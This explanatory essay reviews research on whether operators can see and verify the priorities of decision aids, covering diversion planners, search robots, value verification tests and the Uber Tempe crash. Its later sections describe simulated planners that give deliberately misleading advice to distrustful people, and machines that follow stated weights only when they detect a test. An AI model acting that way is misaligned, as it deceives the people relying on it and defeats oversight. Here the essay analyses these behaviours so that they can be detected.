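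Ho and colleagues tested this kind of situation in a simpler experiment with 12 pilots, using an earlier version of the software, the Emergency Landing Planner. Pilots clicked through slides, with no time limit, and ranked possible airports from best to worst. They saw basic information alone, with a success probability, or with a success probability and reasons. In half of the scenarios, they had the same relevant information as the planner. In the others, they had information the planner lacked, such as that a seriously ill passenger needed a hospital, so its ranking was not the best.

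When the pilots and the planner had the same information, the correlation between their rankings was 0.50 with basic information, 0.78 with the probability and 0.75 with reasons. When the planner was missing something, it was 0.20, 0.16 and 0.42. The 0.42 is worrying because pilots should have departed from the planner's ranking in these cases, but they seem to have followed it more closely after reading its reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. They also warn that the mix of scenarios could have caused the increase, and neither pattern was statistically significant. The results therefore justify little more than a larger experiment on overreliance.

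In the same experiment, pilots trusted the planner significantly more with the display that gave reasons than with the basic one, and their ratings of how safe each airport was came closer to the planner's. Their confidence in their own choices and in the planner's options did not change. On the trust questionnaire, the clearest increases were in pilots' comfort with relying on the planner in future and their wish to have it for a very hard task. The increase in willingness to follow its top recommendation "without hesitation" fell just short of significance. Answers to nearly the same question barely changed in the 2017 experiment, although every participant wanted the tool. Pilots and dispatchers may well find an explained recommendation worth consulting but not be ready to accept it without examining it.

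### Telling operators how often the machine is wrong

In a larger group of experiments, participants were told how reliable a machine was. Reliability is a measure of ability, but it can also reveal something about the machine's weights. Suppose two alarms use the same sensor. One catches 99% of hazards and sounds in 20% of harmless cases, while the other catches 80% and sounds in 2%. The first has the lower threshold, which implies that it gives more weight to missed hazards. An operator who knows both rates for each alarm can tell whether it favors avoiding missed hazards or false alarms, but not the exact weights.

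The results of these experiments are mixed. Luo, Du and Yang review several of them in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 15 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft, and the pilots had fewer ice-related stalls when the aid displayed its current confidence. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people relied more appropriately on a system for telling friend from foe when they knew its reliability. But Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people an aid's hit rate, the share of problems it catches, and found no benefit for trust or performance compared with an earlier experiment in which people didn't know the rate.

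Du, Huang and Yang (2020) suspected that the kind of accuracy figure mattered, so they gave 60 people a threat detector and described its accuracy in one of three ways. People relied on it more appropriately and performed better when they were told either how often it was right overall or how often an alarm (or silence) turned out to be correct. Being told the share of threats it caught and the share of harmless cases in which it stayed silent helped less.

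Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are real hazards, and an alarm sounds for 95% of the hazards and 10% of the harmless cases. It will sound for 19 hazards and 98 harmless cases, so only about 16% of its 117 alarms are genuine. An operator who knows only that the alarm "catches 95% of hazards" might treat every alarm as almost certainly real. Knowing the 16% figure lets the operator compare it with the probability at which responding is worthwhile. If missing a hazard is ten times as bad as responding, that probability is 10%, and the operator should respond. If it is only four times as bad, the probability is 25%, and the operator should not respond without further evidence. The operator needs both a figure about accuracy and a weight to decide, so a display that gives only one leaves them to guess the other.

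Findings on displays that give reasons are also mixed. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Mercado and others (2016) in which people directed a group of unmanned vehicles using software that suggested plans. Trust and performance rose as the software showed its reasoning and then its uncertainty as well. Sadler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transparency raised trust and others in which it had no effect.

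Luo and colleagues ran their own experiment with the treasure-hunt display that lists each possible move with its expected score. Twenty-eight people played five maps with the display and five without it, and reported their trust after each one. With the display, their trust increased and became better calibrated over time, and they accepted more recommendations. This is encouraging because the expected scores reflect how many points each outcome is worth.

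But the players had good reason to accept more of the assistant's advice, because it was aimed at the same points they were trying to earn. The experiment therefore shows that a display can help people rely on a machine when they should. Testing whether it also helps them reject advice they shouldn't follow would require an assistant that sometimes gives bad advice or weighs outcomes differently than they do. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of up to $20, and the players were about 21 years old on average.

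### Pilots who refuse to judge the machine in an emergency

Most of this research assumes that operators will use the extra information to decide, case by case, how far to trust the machine. Some pilots reject the idea. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots about two mock-ups of a diversion aid. In one, the pilot ordered criteria such as flight time and distance to a hospital by importance, and the system ranked airports accordingly. The other warned about particular airports, for example that a storm was approaching, but recommended none. The researchers then asked the pilots what they would do if a no-fly zone that the system didn't know about ruled out the most promising airport.

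Seven of the eight pilots said that being able to rely on the system was a basic condition for using it, and they did not want to ponder whether it was correct in the middle of a decision. One said that doing so would occupy him "more than making the decision myself".

Yet six said they would double-check the system's output, and five would make up their own minds before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues see a tension here, which they attribute to pilots wanting to fit the aid into their own way of deciding without making it their main task to question it. It may help to separate checks a pilot would do anyway, such as looking up the weather at the recommended airport, from working out whether the software has left out an important factor or weighted one wrongly. The second kind is extra work, and an emergency is a bad time to take it on.

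So pilots probably wouldn't study a panel of weights in an emergency. None of the eight asked how the system worked in general, although several wanted to know the reasons for a particular evaluation. Four liked being able to set the criteria, but three found the process too complicated, and three said that the system should be useful without much configuration. A panel of weights also doesn't show which factors the planner leaves out. One pilot said that if an aircraft's landing gear wouldn't come down, he would want to know whether the airport's fire service could lay a carpet of foam and evacuate 180 people. If the planner has no slider for fire services, he could examine every weight without learning that the planner had ignored them.

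The pilots gave these opinions about mock-ups they watched but could not operate, and their opinions shifted as the interviews continued. In a preliminary report, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive warnings to the ranking. By the end of the interviews, five preferred the ranking, mostly because it made good options easier to spot and its screen was less cluttered, and two preferred the warnings. Both reports describe the pilots' refusal to assess the system's trustworthiness during an emergency.

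Pilots could instead learn the system's priorities beforehand. Four of the eight said using it on ordinary flights would help them rely on it later, and four mentioned the extensive training they would receive. One had diverted only four or five times in twelve years, so a tool he opened only in emergencies would always be unfamiliar.

In its 2018 slides, the NASA HAT Lab had already described a design that goes further, in which operators set limits in advance on matters such as risk, delay and fuel. Depending on which limits a proposed solution meets, the software carries it out and informs the operator, carries it out unless the operator objects, offers a choice, or leaves the task to the operator. A dispatcher might, for instance, let the software reroute a flight by itself if the delay is under ten minutes and the risk is very low. She can then consider the priorities and try different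 values at her desk instead of during a fire. But if the software applies different priorities from the ones she approved, it may change the route before she can notice.

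## Does it matter whether the operator agrees with the weights?

Dispatchers in NASA's 2017 experiment could use a slider to change the planner's weights if they disliked them. Operators without a slider have to work with the weights the designers chose, which may differ from their own. Bhat and Shi tested how much such a difference affects trust in two experiments with the building-search task, one with 30 students at the University of Michigan and one with 24.

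### Three robots and two starting points

Each student directed a soldier through three missions of 40 buildings, with a different robot giving advice in each. The fixed robot assumed that the student weighed health against time the same way it did. The observing robot estimated the student's weighting from their choices, but used the estimate only to predict the student's trust and behaviour, and still based its advice on its own weighting. The adopting robot made the same kind of estimate and based its advice on that estimate.

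In the first experiment, the researchers had data from earlier students, who mostly leaned towards saving health, so all three robots started close to what a typical student wanted. In the second, the robots started from a uniform estimate, which treats every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the fixed and observing robots also took their own weights from this estimate, which has an average of 0.5.

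| | Good start: fixed | Good start: observing | Good start: adopting | Uniform start: fixed | Uniform start: observing | Uniform start: adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
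| Intention to rely (seven-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform start, students trusted the adopting robot much more than the other two. They also found the work less frustrating and thought they had performed better. But their measured performance did not differ significantly between the robots.

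The performance score combines the health and time left at the end, using the weights each student stated before the mission. A student who put 0.8 on health and finished with 60% of the soldier's health and 20% of the time would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. The score measures how well students did by their own priorities, but doesn't measure whether those priorities were good ones for the mission.

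Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance hardly changed because students could usually decide for themselves. They saw the drone's reading and the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and they acted much the same whichever robot was advising them. If so, agreement rose from 28 buildings to 36 mostly because the robot's advice moved closer to the students' own choices, and the increase doesn't show that students relied on the robot in eight more buildings.

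Students may also have distrusted the two robots that didn't adopt their weights because those robots seemed reckless, whatever the students' own weights were. In the simulated version of the task, a robot with a weight of 0.5 never advises waiting for protection. If the experiment scaled its losses in the same way, students were comparing a robot that had learned to be cautious from them with two that kept advising them to send the soldier in unprotected. Testing this explanation would take students who care more about speed than health, but Bhat and Shi say that people doing this task tend to favour health.

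With the good start, adopting the student's weights brought no gain in trust, probably because there was little left to adapt. Students reported a lower intention to rely on the adopting robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adopting robot's small adjustments made it less predictable. The difference could also be due to chance, because they compared the robots on seven measures. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of at least one false positive. The measures overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but not low enough to rule out chance.

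The fixed robot with a good start earned slightly more trust (0.73) than the adopting robot that had to learn from nothing (0.65). The scores come from separate experiments with different students, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that finding out beforehand what operators typically want can provide most of the benefit of adapting to each one. Bhat and Shi point out that this is easier with students from one university than with a varied workforce.

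These findings all come from 54 people. The 2024 book chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports the second experiment again as its user study, with the same 24 students and figures. The 2023 paper reports the same design with 12 engineering students and says data collection was still under way, so those 12 are probably among the 24.

None of the students saw the robot's weights. The screen showed the drone's reading, the search times and the recommendation, and the researchers didn't tell students which robot they had. The experiments therefore show what happens when a robot's advice fits or doesn't fit a person's priorities, but not whether disclosing the weights would make a disagreement better or worse.

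A soldier who learns that the robot gives less weight to his health than he does might stop listening to it, or he might make better use of its advice. Suppose his weight on health is 0.8 and he knows that the robot's is 0.6. With equal losses, the robot advises waiting only if it puts the risk above 67%. That is well above his own threshold of 25%, so he can accept the advice. If the robot advises going in, he knows only that it puts the risk below 67%, so he should look at the reading himself. The robot in these experiments had background information about the buildings that the students lacked, and a student who didn't know the weights could not tell whether surprising advice came from that information or from different priorities.

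### Disagreement and danger

Bhat and colleagues varied the share of buildings with a gunman in their simulations. They found that a mismatch between the person's weights and the system's reduced trust a lot when many buildings had a gunman, but only a little when few did. The simulated person gains trust after a building if the advice was at least as good as the alternative, judged by his own weights and what was inside, and loses trust otherwise.

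Suppose a cautious person with a weight of 0.8 gets advice on 40 buildings from a robot with a weight of 0.5, which always says "go in". If each loss is 10 points before weighting, he loses 8 points by going in when there is a gunman and 2 by waiting. He loses nothing by going into an empty building. He therefore considers the advice bad only for the buildings with a gunman, which is 12 of the 40 if 30% have one and 28 if 70% do. A robot that shared his weight would advise waiting outside most buildings with a gunman and entering most empty ones, because the drone's readings usually distinguish them. He would then consider few of its recommendations bad at either rate.

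The same thing happens when the robot is more cautious than the person. A person with a weight of 0.4 would rather meet a gunman (a loss of 4) than wait (a loss of 6). A robot with a weight of 0.7 advises waiting when the reading is above 43%, which happens mostly in occupied buildings. The person again counts about 12 bad recommendations in the quiet town and 28 in the dangerous one.

An operator could therefore trust a machine through months of routine work and discover only in the first really dangerous situation that its priorities differ from his. Until then, his trust would be based mostly on cases where his weights and the machine's both gave acceptable results.

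In one simulated case, agreement doesn't help. An extremely cautious robot advises an equally cautious person, who judges the advice by its outcome. Suppose both have a weight of 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 5%. The robot then advises waiting even when the drone reports a 10% chance of danger. This is right by their shared weights, because the expected loss over ten such buildings is 0.95 for going in and 0.5 for waiting. But nine out of ten such buildings turn out to be empty. The person's trust therefore suffers more in the quiet town, where 28 of the 40 buildings are empty. The person counts up to 28 wasted waits there, compared with up to 12 in the dangerous town.

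How far this applies to people depends on whether they judge advice by outcomes as strictly as the simulated person does. The experiment may have encouraged students to do so, because the screen where they rated their trust reminded them whether the building had contained a gunman. But the screen also repeated the drone's reading, so they could have considered the odds. The experiment also used only one level of danger, with gunmen in 23 of the 40 buildings. Its results fit the simulation of a dangerous town, but it didn't test whether disagreement matters less in a quiet one.

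If people do judge by outcomes, a designer could show them more outcomes at once. A soldier who learns that two of his last 20 buildings with a 10% reading contained a gunman has a better basis for judging a cautious robot than one who remembers only that the last building was empty.

### Seeing the machine's priorities next to one's own

An experiment on cars comes closer to disclosure. Verberne, Ham and Midden, in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, asked 61 people to rank comfort, energy efficiency and speed as driving goals. They described three adaptive cruise control systems, which help with accelerating and braking, and printed each system's ranking alongside the participant's. The rankings were identical for about half of the participants, while the others saw the reverse of their own ranking.

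People who read about a system whose ranking matched their own rated it as more trustworthy (4.40 against 3.95 on a seven-point scale). The evidence for this difference is modest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction, and a two-sided test on the same data would give a p-value of about .07. The evidence was stronger for acceptability, where the ratings were 0.58 against −0.10 on a scale from −2 to +2.

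A system also scored higher for trustworthiness when it told the driver what the car was doing. One system took over the pedals and told the driver when and how hard it would brake or accelerate. It scored 4.10, while another that took over without telling the driver anything scored 3.65. This gap of 0.45 is the same as the gap between shared and reversed goals.

Verberne and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the ranking because participants in their earlier experiment, which included it, might simply have preferred a safe system to an unsafe one. Leaving it out makes the result stronger evidence about shared goals, but less informative about machines that weigh injury against delay. Participants also only read descriptions and never drove. Since every participant saw the system's ranking, the experiment can't show whether drivers, including those who disagree with a system's priorities,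 would trust it more if those priorities stayed hidden.

Agreement on broad values is harder to engineer. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, had 89 people rank ten general values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, through a questionnaire. Five software agents then advised each person on rescuing a hostage. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added remarks meant to express a different pair of values, from the person's top two down to the bottom two. The agent for security and self-direction, for instance, let people choose their own equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper over to the police.

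The design didn't work as planned, because people rated the agent built on their third and fourth values as more similar to themselves than the one built on their first and second. The researchers therefore dropped the five categories and looked at whether people trusted an agent more when it seemed more similar to them. The correlation was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust.

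The association is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish that similar values cause trust. People answered both questionnaires about the same agent one after the other, and someone who liked an agent's advice could easily have given it high marks on both. Of those who explained why they had picked one agent to take into the building, 42% mentioned common values. Another 23% mentioned balanced advice, such as a mix of risk-taking and following protocol, so some people wanted an adviser who would moderate them.

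Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, offers two explanations for why the design failed. Some values that people ranked highly in general, such as self-direction, had little to do with saving a hostage, whereas security and stimulation were relevant. People may also have read different values into the agents' remarks than the researchers intended. Either way, a questionnaire about what matters in people's lives seems a poor guide to the weights they would want in a specific task. An airline that wants its planner to agree with its dispatchers should ask them how much weight to give fuel and hospitals.

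### Whose weights count in a crew?

Bhat and Shi's robots advised one person at a time. In a crew, matching one member's weights can mean disagreeing with another's. Suppose two soldiers search together, one with a health weight of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. With equal losses, the first would wait at any reading above 11% and the second only at readings above 67%.

There is more than one way to compromise between the two soldiers. Averaging their weights gives 0.75, and so a threshold of 33%, while averaging their thresholds gives 39%. If the drone reports 36%, the soldiers wait under the first method and go in under the second. Under either method, the cautious soldier will sometimes think the robot sends them in too readily, and the hurried one will sometimes think it is wrong to hold them back.

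The robot could instead use the weights of the person in charge. An airline captain already has final authority over the flight, so this would follow existing lines of responsibility. But the first officer is there partly to notice the captain's mistakes, and may find it harder to object if the robot always uses the captain's weights. The robot could also use the weights of whoever would get hurt. That works for a soldier entering a building alone, but less well if a delay endangers hostages inside or the rest of the unit.

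When people outside the crew bear the consequences, as a sick passenger does, there is a good case for the organisation to set the weights in advance and take responsibility for them. The machine can then flag the cases where a crew's disagreement about the weights would change the decision. The two soldiers, for example, agree on every building with a reading below 11% or above 67%, so they need to discuss only the buildings in between.

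Crews are even harder to design for when the software learns weights. The method Bhat and Shi used treats every choice as evidence about a single unchanging weight. If a cautious soldier makes 30 choices and then hands over to a hurried one, the robot will keep giving cautious advice until enough new choices outweigh the old ones. To the second soldier, the robot would seem to ignore his choices at first and then gradually change its advice. The designer could avoid this by keeping a separate estimate for each person, provided the robot can identify who is deciding.

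### When the machine should not match its operator

A machine with the same weights and information as the operator recommends what the operator would have chosen anyway. It can still save effort or catch an arithmetic error, but it can't correct a bad priority. Bhat and colleagues similarly note that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task. Bhat and Shi give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against long-term recovery. If the robot fully adopted the patient's wish to avoid pain today, it might prescribe too little exercise to help.

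Pilots' reluctance to climb towards an aircraft above them and their preference for long runways can also be dangerous. A collision avoidance system or planner built to follow these preferences would probably be popular, but it would fail when pilots most need advice that goes against them.

There is also a case for matching the operator's preferences, because advice helps only if people take it. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) questions the common assumption that a decision aid should complement human knowledge, and reports that aids which make errors similar to human ones may have benefits. The paper is about errors, but the same trade-off arises with weights. A planner that is slightly too close to the pilot's preferences may prevent more accidents than a better one that the pilot switches off.

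A robot that learns from behaviour can also treat an error as a preference. Suppose a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 wrongly believes that the drone's risk readings are too high, so he halves them. He waits only when the drone reports a risk above 50%, as would someone with a weight of 0.67 who trusts the readings. If the robot adopts 0.67, it will advise him to enter buildings with a 40% risk. He will probably agree with this advice, though he would never enter those buildings if he believed the reading.

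The same software learns least from the operators who trust it most. It assumes that an operator with a trust level of 0.9 follows the advice nine times out of ten and otherwise uses their own judgement. Suppose that without advice they would choose the advised action 80% of the time under one possible weight and 20% of the time under another. Following the advice then has a probability of 0.98 under the first weight and 0.92 under the second, so the robot learns almost nothing when they follow it. Rejecting it has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, so a rejection is fairly strong evidence for the second weight. An operator who accepts everything therefore leaves the robot close to its starting weight, and may appear to share its priorities.

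Keeping the robot's weights different from the operator's is also risky, because a robot that predicts how people will react can choose its advice to influence them. Bhat and colleagues (2023) describe earlier simulations in which a robot could manipulate a person's trust unless its designers explicitly rewarded it for gaining trust. They write that this problem goes away with their newer model of human behaviour, as long as the robot and the person have the same weights.

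Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between fully matching the operator's weights and not matching them at all, though they haven't tested one. One version would let the robot adapt within limits, which would reduce disagreement while still protecting the operator from his own haste. If a commander allows health weights between 0.7 and 0.9, a soldier whose own weight is 0.6 gets a robot with 0.7, which advises waiting when the reading is above 43%. He disagrees with it only when the reading is between 43% and 67%. With a robot fixed at 0.8, he would disagree between 25% and 67%, nearly twice the range.

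Someone has to tell the operator that there are limits to how far the robot will adapt. If he expects it to learn his priorities and it stops at a weight of 0.7, he may conclude that it is broken or that its makers misled him. The display also has to update when the weight changes. If it still shows 0.8 after the robot has moved to 0.7, it creates a priority mismatch.

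## How do stated and actual priorities come apart, and how is it found out?

A display or manual can go out of date when engineers retune a machine. A guide to the penalties in ACAS X written after the third of its nine rounds of tuning would have been wrong by the ninth unless someone had revised it. This is most likely to happen when one team tunes the software and another writes the manual.

The software can also have the right weights but measure an outcome badly. Suppose a flight-diversion planner gives medical care a weight of 0.7 and measures it by the distance from the runway to the nearest trauma centre. Distance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about. On this measure, an airport three miles from a full hospital scores better than one ten miles from a hospital with a surgeon waiting. A dispatcher who disagrees with the planner's choice won't find the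 cause by checking the sliders, because they show the weight she would have chosen.

Some software doesn't assign weights to outcomes. A designer could train the search robot to imitate experienced soldiers instead of weighing outcomes. Its advice might then depend on things like the building's height, so that it recommends waiting outside a tower when the risk is 30% but entering a bungalow when the risk is 60%. Someone could still calculate the health weight that best fits this advice, but that weight would average over many habits and often mispredict the advice for a particular building.

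One program may make the robot's decisions while another writes its explanations. Suppose the robot advises the soldier to go in because the armoured robot's battery is low. The second program receives only the drone's reading and the recommendation, and writes that the risk is too small to justify the delay. This explanation fits the advice but gives the wrong reason, and a soldier who infers the robot's priorities from it will underestimate how much weight the robot gives to health.

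Finally, a manufacturer may misstate the weights on purpose. It could advertise a robot as cautious because soldiers want that, but tune it for speed because the army pays per building searched. The robot's advice would look the same as if nobody had updated its display. Investigators could therefore detect the mismatch from the advice, but they would have to look for the motive in design documents and records of changes.

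### Planners that predict the operator's trust

A robot may also depart from its stated weights because its software predicts how the operator will react. Guo, Shi and Yang simulated this kind of planning software in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). In their mission, which is much like the building search, a robot scans 15 sites in turn and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The software keeps estimating the person's trust and chooses its advice based on how it will affect the whole mission.

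The system puts a weight of 1 on health and 0.2 on time. Searching without the gear loses 110 points if there is a threat and 6 if there isn't. Searching with it loses 61 points if there is a threat and 50 if there isn't. The gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47%. At 60%, for example, the average loss is 56.6 points with the gear and 68.4 without it.

The planner's advice at 60% depends on what it assumes about people who distrust it. One version, based on reverse psychology, assumes that a person who rejects the advice does the opposite. If trust is one third, the person follows the advice a third of the time. Recommending the gear then gives an average loss of about 64.5, while recommending against it gives about 60.5, because the person will put the gear on two times out of three. The planner therefore recommends against the gear, even though wearing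 it gives the lower loss.

This advice will usually look wrong afterwards, which lowers trust further and makes the person's contrary choices more predictable. Guo and colleagues found that very low trust was almost as valuable to this planner as very high trust. When trust was near the middle, the planner tended to lower it, because in their model a failure lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it.

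Another version assumes that distrustful people ignore the advice and decide for themselves. Misleading advice then gains nothing, because it affects only the choices of people who follow it, and this planner gave honest advice. When initial trust was low and the robot's scans were accurate, a planner that wrongly assumed people would do the opposite of its advice had an average mission cost of 809 points, compared with 711 for one that correctly assumed they would ignore it.

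To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for advice that raises trust, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the fifteenth. With the bonus, the planner gave mostly honest advice early on but still misled distrustful people at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain. The bonus barely raised the mission's cost when people started out fairly trusting. When they started out distrustful and actually did the opposite of the planner's advice, it raised their final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but also raised the mission's cost by about 8%.

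These are simulations, and the cited evidence for reverse psychology comes from people dealing with other people. If a real planner worked this way, an operator might see it recommend the gear at a 30% risk and advise against it at 60%. No weights on health and time can produce that pattern, because any weights that favour the gear at 30% also favour it at 60%. The bonus for trust is another priority, which a display of health and time would leave out.

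### Catching a mismatch from the advice

Suppose the search robot's display shows a health weight of 0.8. If the losses are equal, its threshold should be 25%. A soldier writes down the robot's advice at four buildings.

| Drone's reading | Advice that 0.8 requires | Advice given | Health weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Wait | Go in | Up to 0.77 |
| 40% | Wait | Go in | Up to 0.71 |
| 50% | Wait | Go in | Up to 0.67 |
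| 70% | Wait | Wait | At least 0.59 |

The last column comes from solving the threshold formula for w, which gives w = 1/(1 + t) for a threshold of t. Going in at 50% means the threshold is at least 0.5, so w is at most 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Waiting at 70% means the threshold is at most 0.7, so w is at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. If the robot uses a single weight, that weight is between about 0.59 and 0.67, not 0.8.

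The soldier would learn nothing more from a building with a reading of 90%, because the robot would advise waiting there with any weight above about 0.53. He would also learn nothing from a reading of 10%, because the robot would advise going in with any weight below about 0.91. The most useful next reading would be about 60%. If the robot advises waiting, its weight is at least 0.625, and if it advises going in, its weight is at most 0.625.

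The soldier can't choose what the drone reports, so he may wait a long time for a useful case, which is a reading between the stated threshold and the actual one. If one building in 20 has such a reading, he has a 13% chance of seeing none in a mission of 40 buildings. If one in 100 does, the chance is 67%.

Even these four pieces of advice don't prove that the display is wrong. In Bhat and Shi's experiments, the robot had background information about the buildings that people lacked. Suppose the soldier's robot has intelligence on each of the four buildings, of a kind that is four times as likely to turn up if a building is empty as if it holds a gunman. This divides the odds of a gunman by four, so the readings of 30%, 40% and 50% become about 10%, 14% and 20%, all below the stated threshold, while 70% becomes about 37%, still above it. A robot with a weight of 0.8 would then give exactly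 the advice in the table.

The soldier can look for unexpectedly cautious advice. Good private information should sometimes show that a building is more dangerous than the drone suggests, so that the robot advises waiting even at a reading of 10%. A lower weight on health never makes the robot more cautious. If all the surprising advice is to go in, private information becomes a less convincing explanation, though the town could also be safer than the drone's readings imply.

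Different estimates of the losses are harder to rule out. If the robot expects a loss of 25 points from the armoured robot's delay and 10 from an injury, its threshold with a weight of 0.8 on health is (0.2 × 25)/(0.8 × 10), or about 63%. That also fits all four pieces of advice. Guo and colleagues point out that changing the units of health and time has the same effect as changing the weights. So if the robot always overestimates the delay by the same factor, the soldier can't tell this from a lower weight on health, however much of its advice he sees. He needs to see the probability and the losses behind each recommendation.

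### Inferring weights and testing them

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to weights. Given some behaviour, it searches for rules for scoring outcomes that would make that behaviour the best choice. It is called inverse because reinforcement learning starts with a scoring rule and searches for behaviour that scores well.

Each choice the robot makes narrows the weights it could have. Call its weight on health a and its weight on time b, which need not add up to 1. With equal losses, going in at 50% means that 0.5a is no more than b, and waiting at 70% means that 0.7a is at least b. Weights of 10 and 6 satisfy both conditions, as do 5 and 3, because only the ratio matters. Weights of zero also satisfy them, since a robot that gives no weight to either outcome could recommend anything. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call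 the full set of scoring rules that fit a machine's behaviour the consistent reward set. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes the zeros and the multiples, which leaves a between 0.59 and 0.67.

This calculation assumes that the robot never makes a mistake. Bhat and Shi's software allowed for mistakes by people, assuming that they often choose the worse option when two options are nearly equal but rarely when one is much worse. The same method can be applied to a robot to infer its weights from its advice.

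As a simplified example, suppose a robot gives advice that contradicts its weight one time in ten, at random, and the soldier thinks there is a 1% chance that its actual weight is 0.62 instead of 0.8. The robot is nine times as likely to recommend going in at 30% if its weight is 0.62, so after one such recommendation he should raise the 1% to about 8%. Three such recommendations, at 30%, 40% and 50%, are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely with the lower weight, so he should then be about 88% sure that the weight is 0.62. But the multiplication is valid only if the random contradictions are independent. Three recommendations that share a cause, such as a faulty sensor, provide little more evidence than one.

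Checking a particular claim takes less work than estimating a weight from scratch. Brown and colleagues look for a small set of questions, like a driver's test, that can show whether a given machine shares a person's values. They call a machine exactly aligned if its behaviour is always the best possible by the person's scoring rule, and approximately aligned if it never falls short of the best by more than a fixed amount in any situation.

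A tester can check a stated weight with the same kind of test by using the stated scoring rule in place of the person's. To test the claim of 0.8, the tester could ask the search robot for its advice at 20% and at 30%. A robot that sends the soldier in at 20% and holds him back at 30% has a weight between 0.77 and 0.83, assuming it uses a single weight and the stated losses. The robot in the table would fail the test at 30%.

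In an example from Brown and colleagues, a machine crosses a grid to reach a goal. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each white square it crosses and 50 for each blue square, which represents water. A tester can verify the machine's priorities by asking just two questions, whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more white squares and whether it prefers white squares to water. Brown and colleagues prove that short tests like this work if the machine always chooses the best option by its own scoring rule and that rule is a weighted sum of factors the tester knows. The machine must also reveal its weights, its scores or its preferences between whole courses of action.

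That last condition is a problem when the statement itself is in doubt. If the robot's software reports a weight of 0.8 and the soldier suspects the display, asking the software again doesn't help. He has to judge by what the robot does, and Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible that way. A machine that gives the right answer in some situation might do something else the next time. Tests based on actions can come close, however. In simulated grids, the best of three methods was nearly always right, although it needed more questions than the shortest test.

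Tests are also harder to write when people can't put numbers on their own priorities. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from choices between pairs of manoeuvres. When a simulated person made the choices, the best tests classified every machine correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's choices was right 72% of the time.

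A machine can also pass the test and then behave differently in use. A manufacturer could program it to follow the stated weights whenever it detects a test. Guo and colleagues' planner might do something similar without anyone intending it, because it gives honest advice to people who trust it. An inspector whom the software treats as trusting would not see the advice it gives to a distrustful soldier.

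### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The final report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes emergency braking rules that would have been very hard to discover by watching the car drive.

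The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise,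 it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Any alarm involves this trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe is harder to explain as a weighing of outcomes. Suppose that, after the delay, hard braking would stop the car just short of a pedestrian in one case, and in another would cut the speed of impact with a pedestrian from 35 mph to 10. The software would brake hard in the first case and slow down gently in the second. Any weight on injury large enough to justify hard braking in the first case would almost certainly justify it in the second. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

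Uber expected operators to make up for these limits. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says operators learned to keep their hands and feet hovering over the steering wheel and brake pedal, ready to take control immediately. The final report says the training also covered the system's limitations, but its description of the training mentions neither the one-second delay nor the rule against braking to soften a crash, so it is unclear whether operators knew about either. The car gave no alert when the delay began.

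The crash is weak evidence that hidden priorities misled this operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as one contributing factor. The software had also failed to recognise the danger for more than four seconds before the delay.

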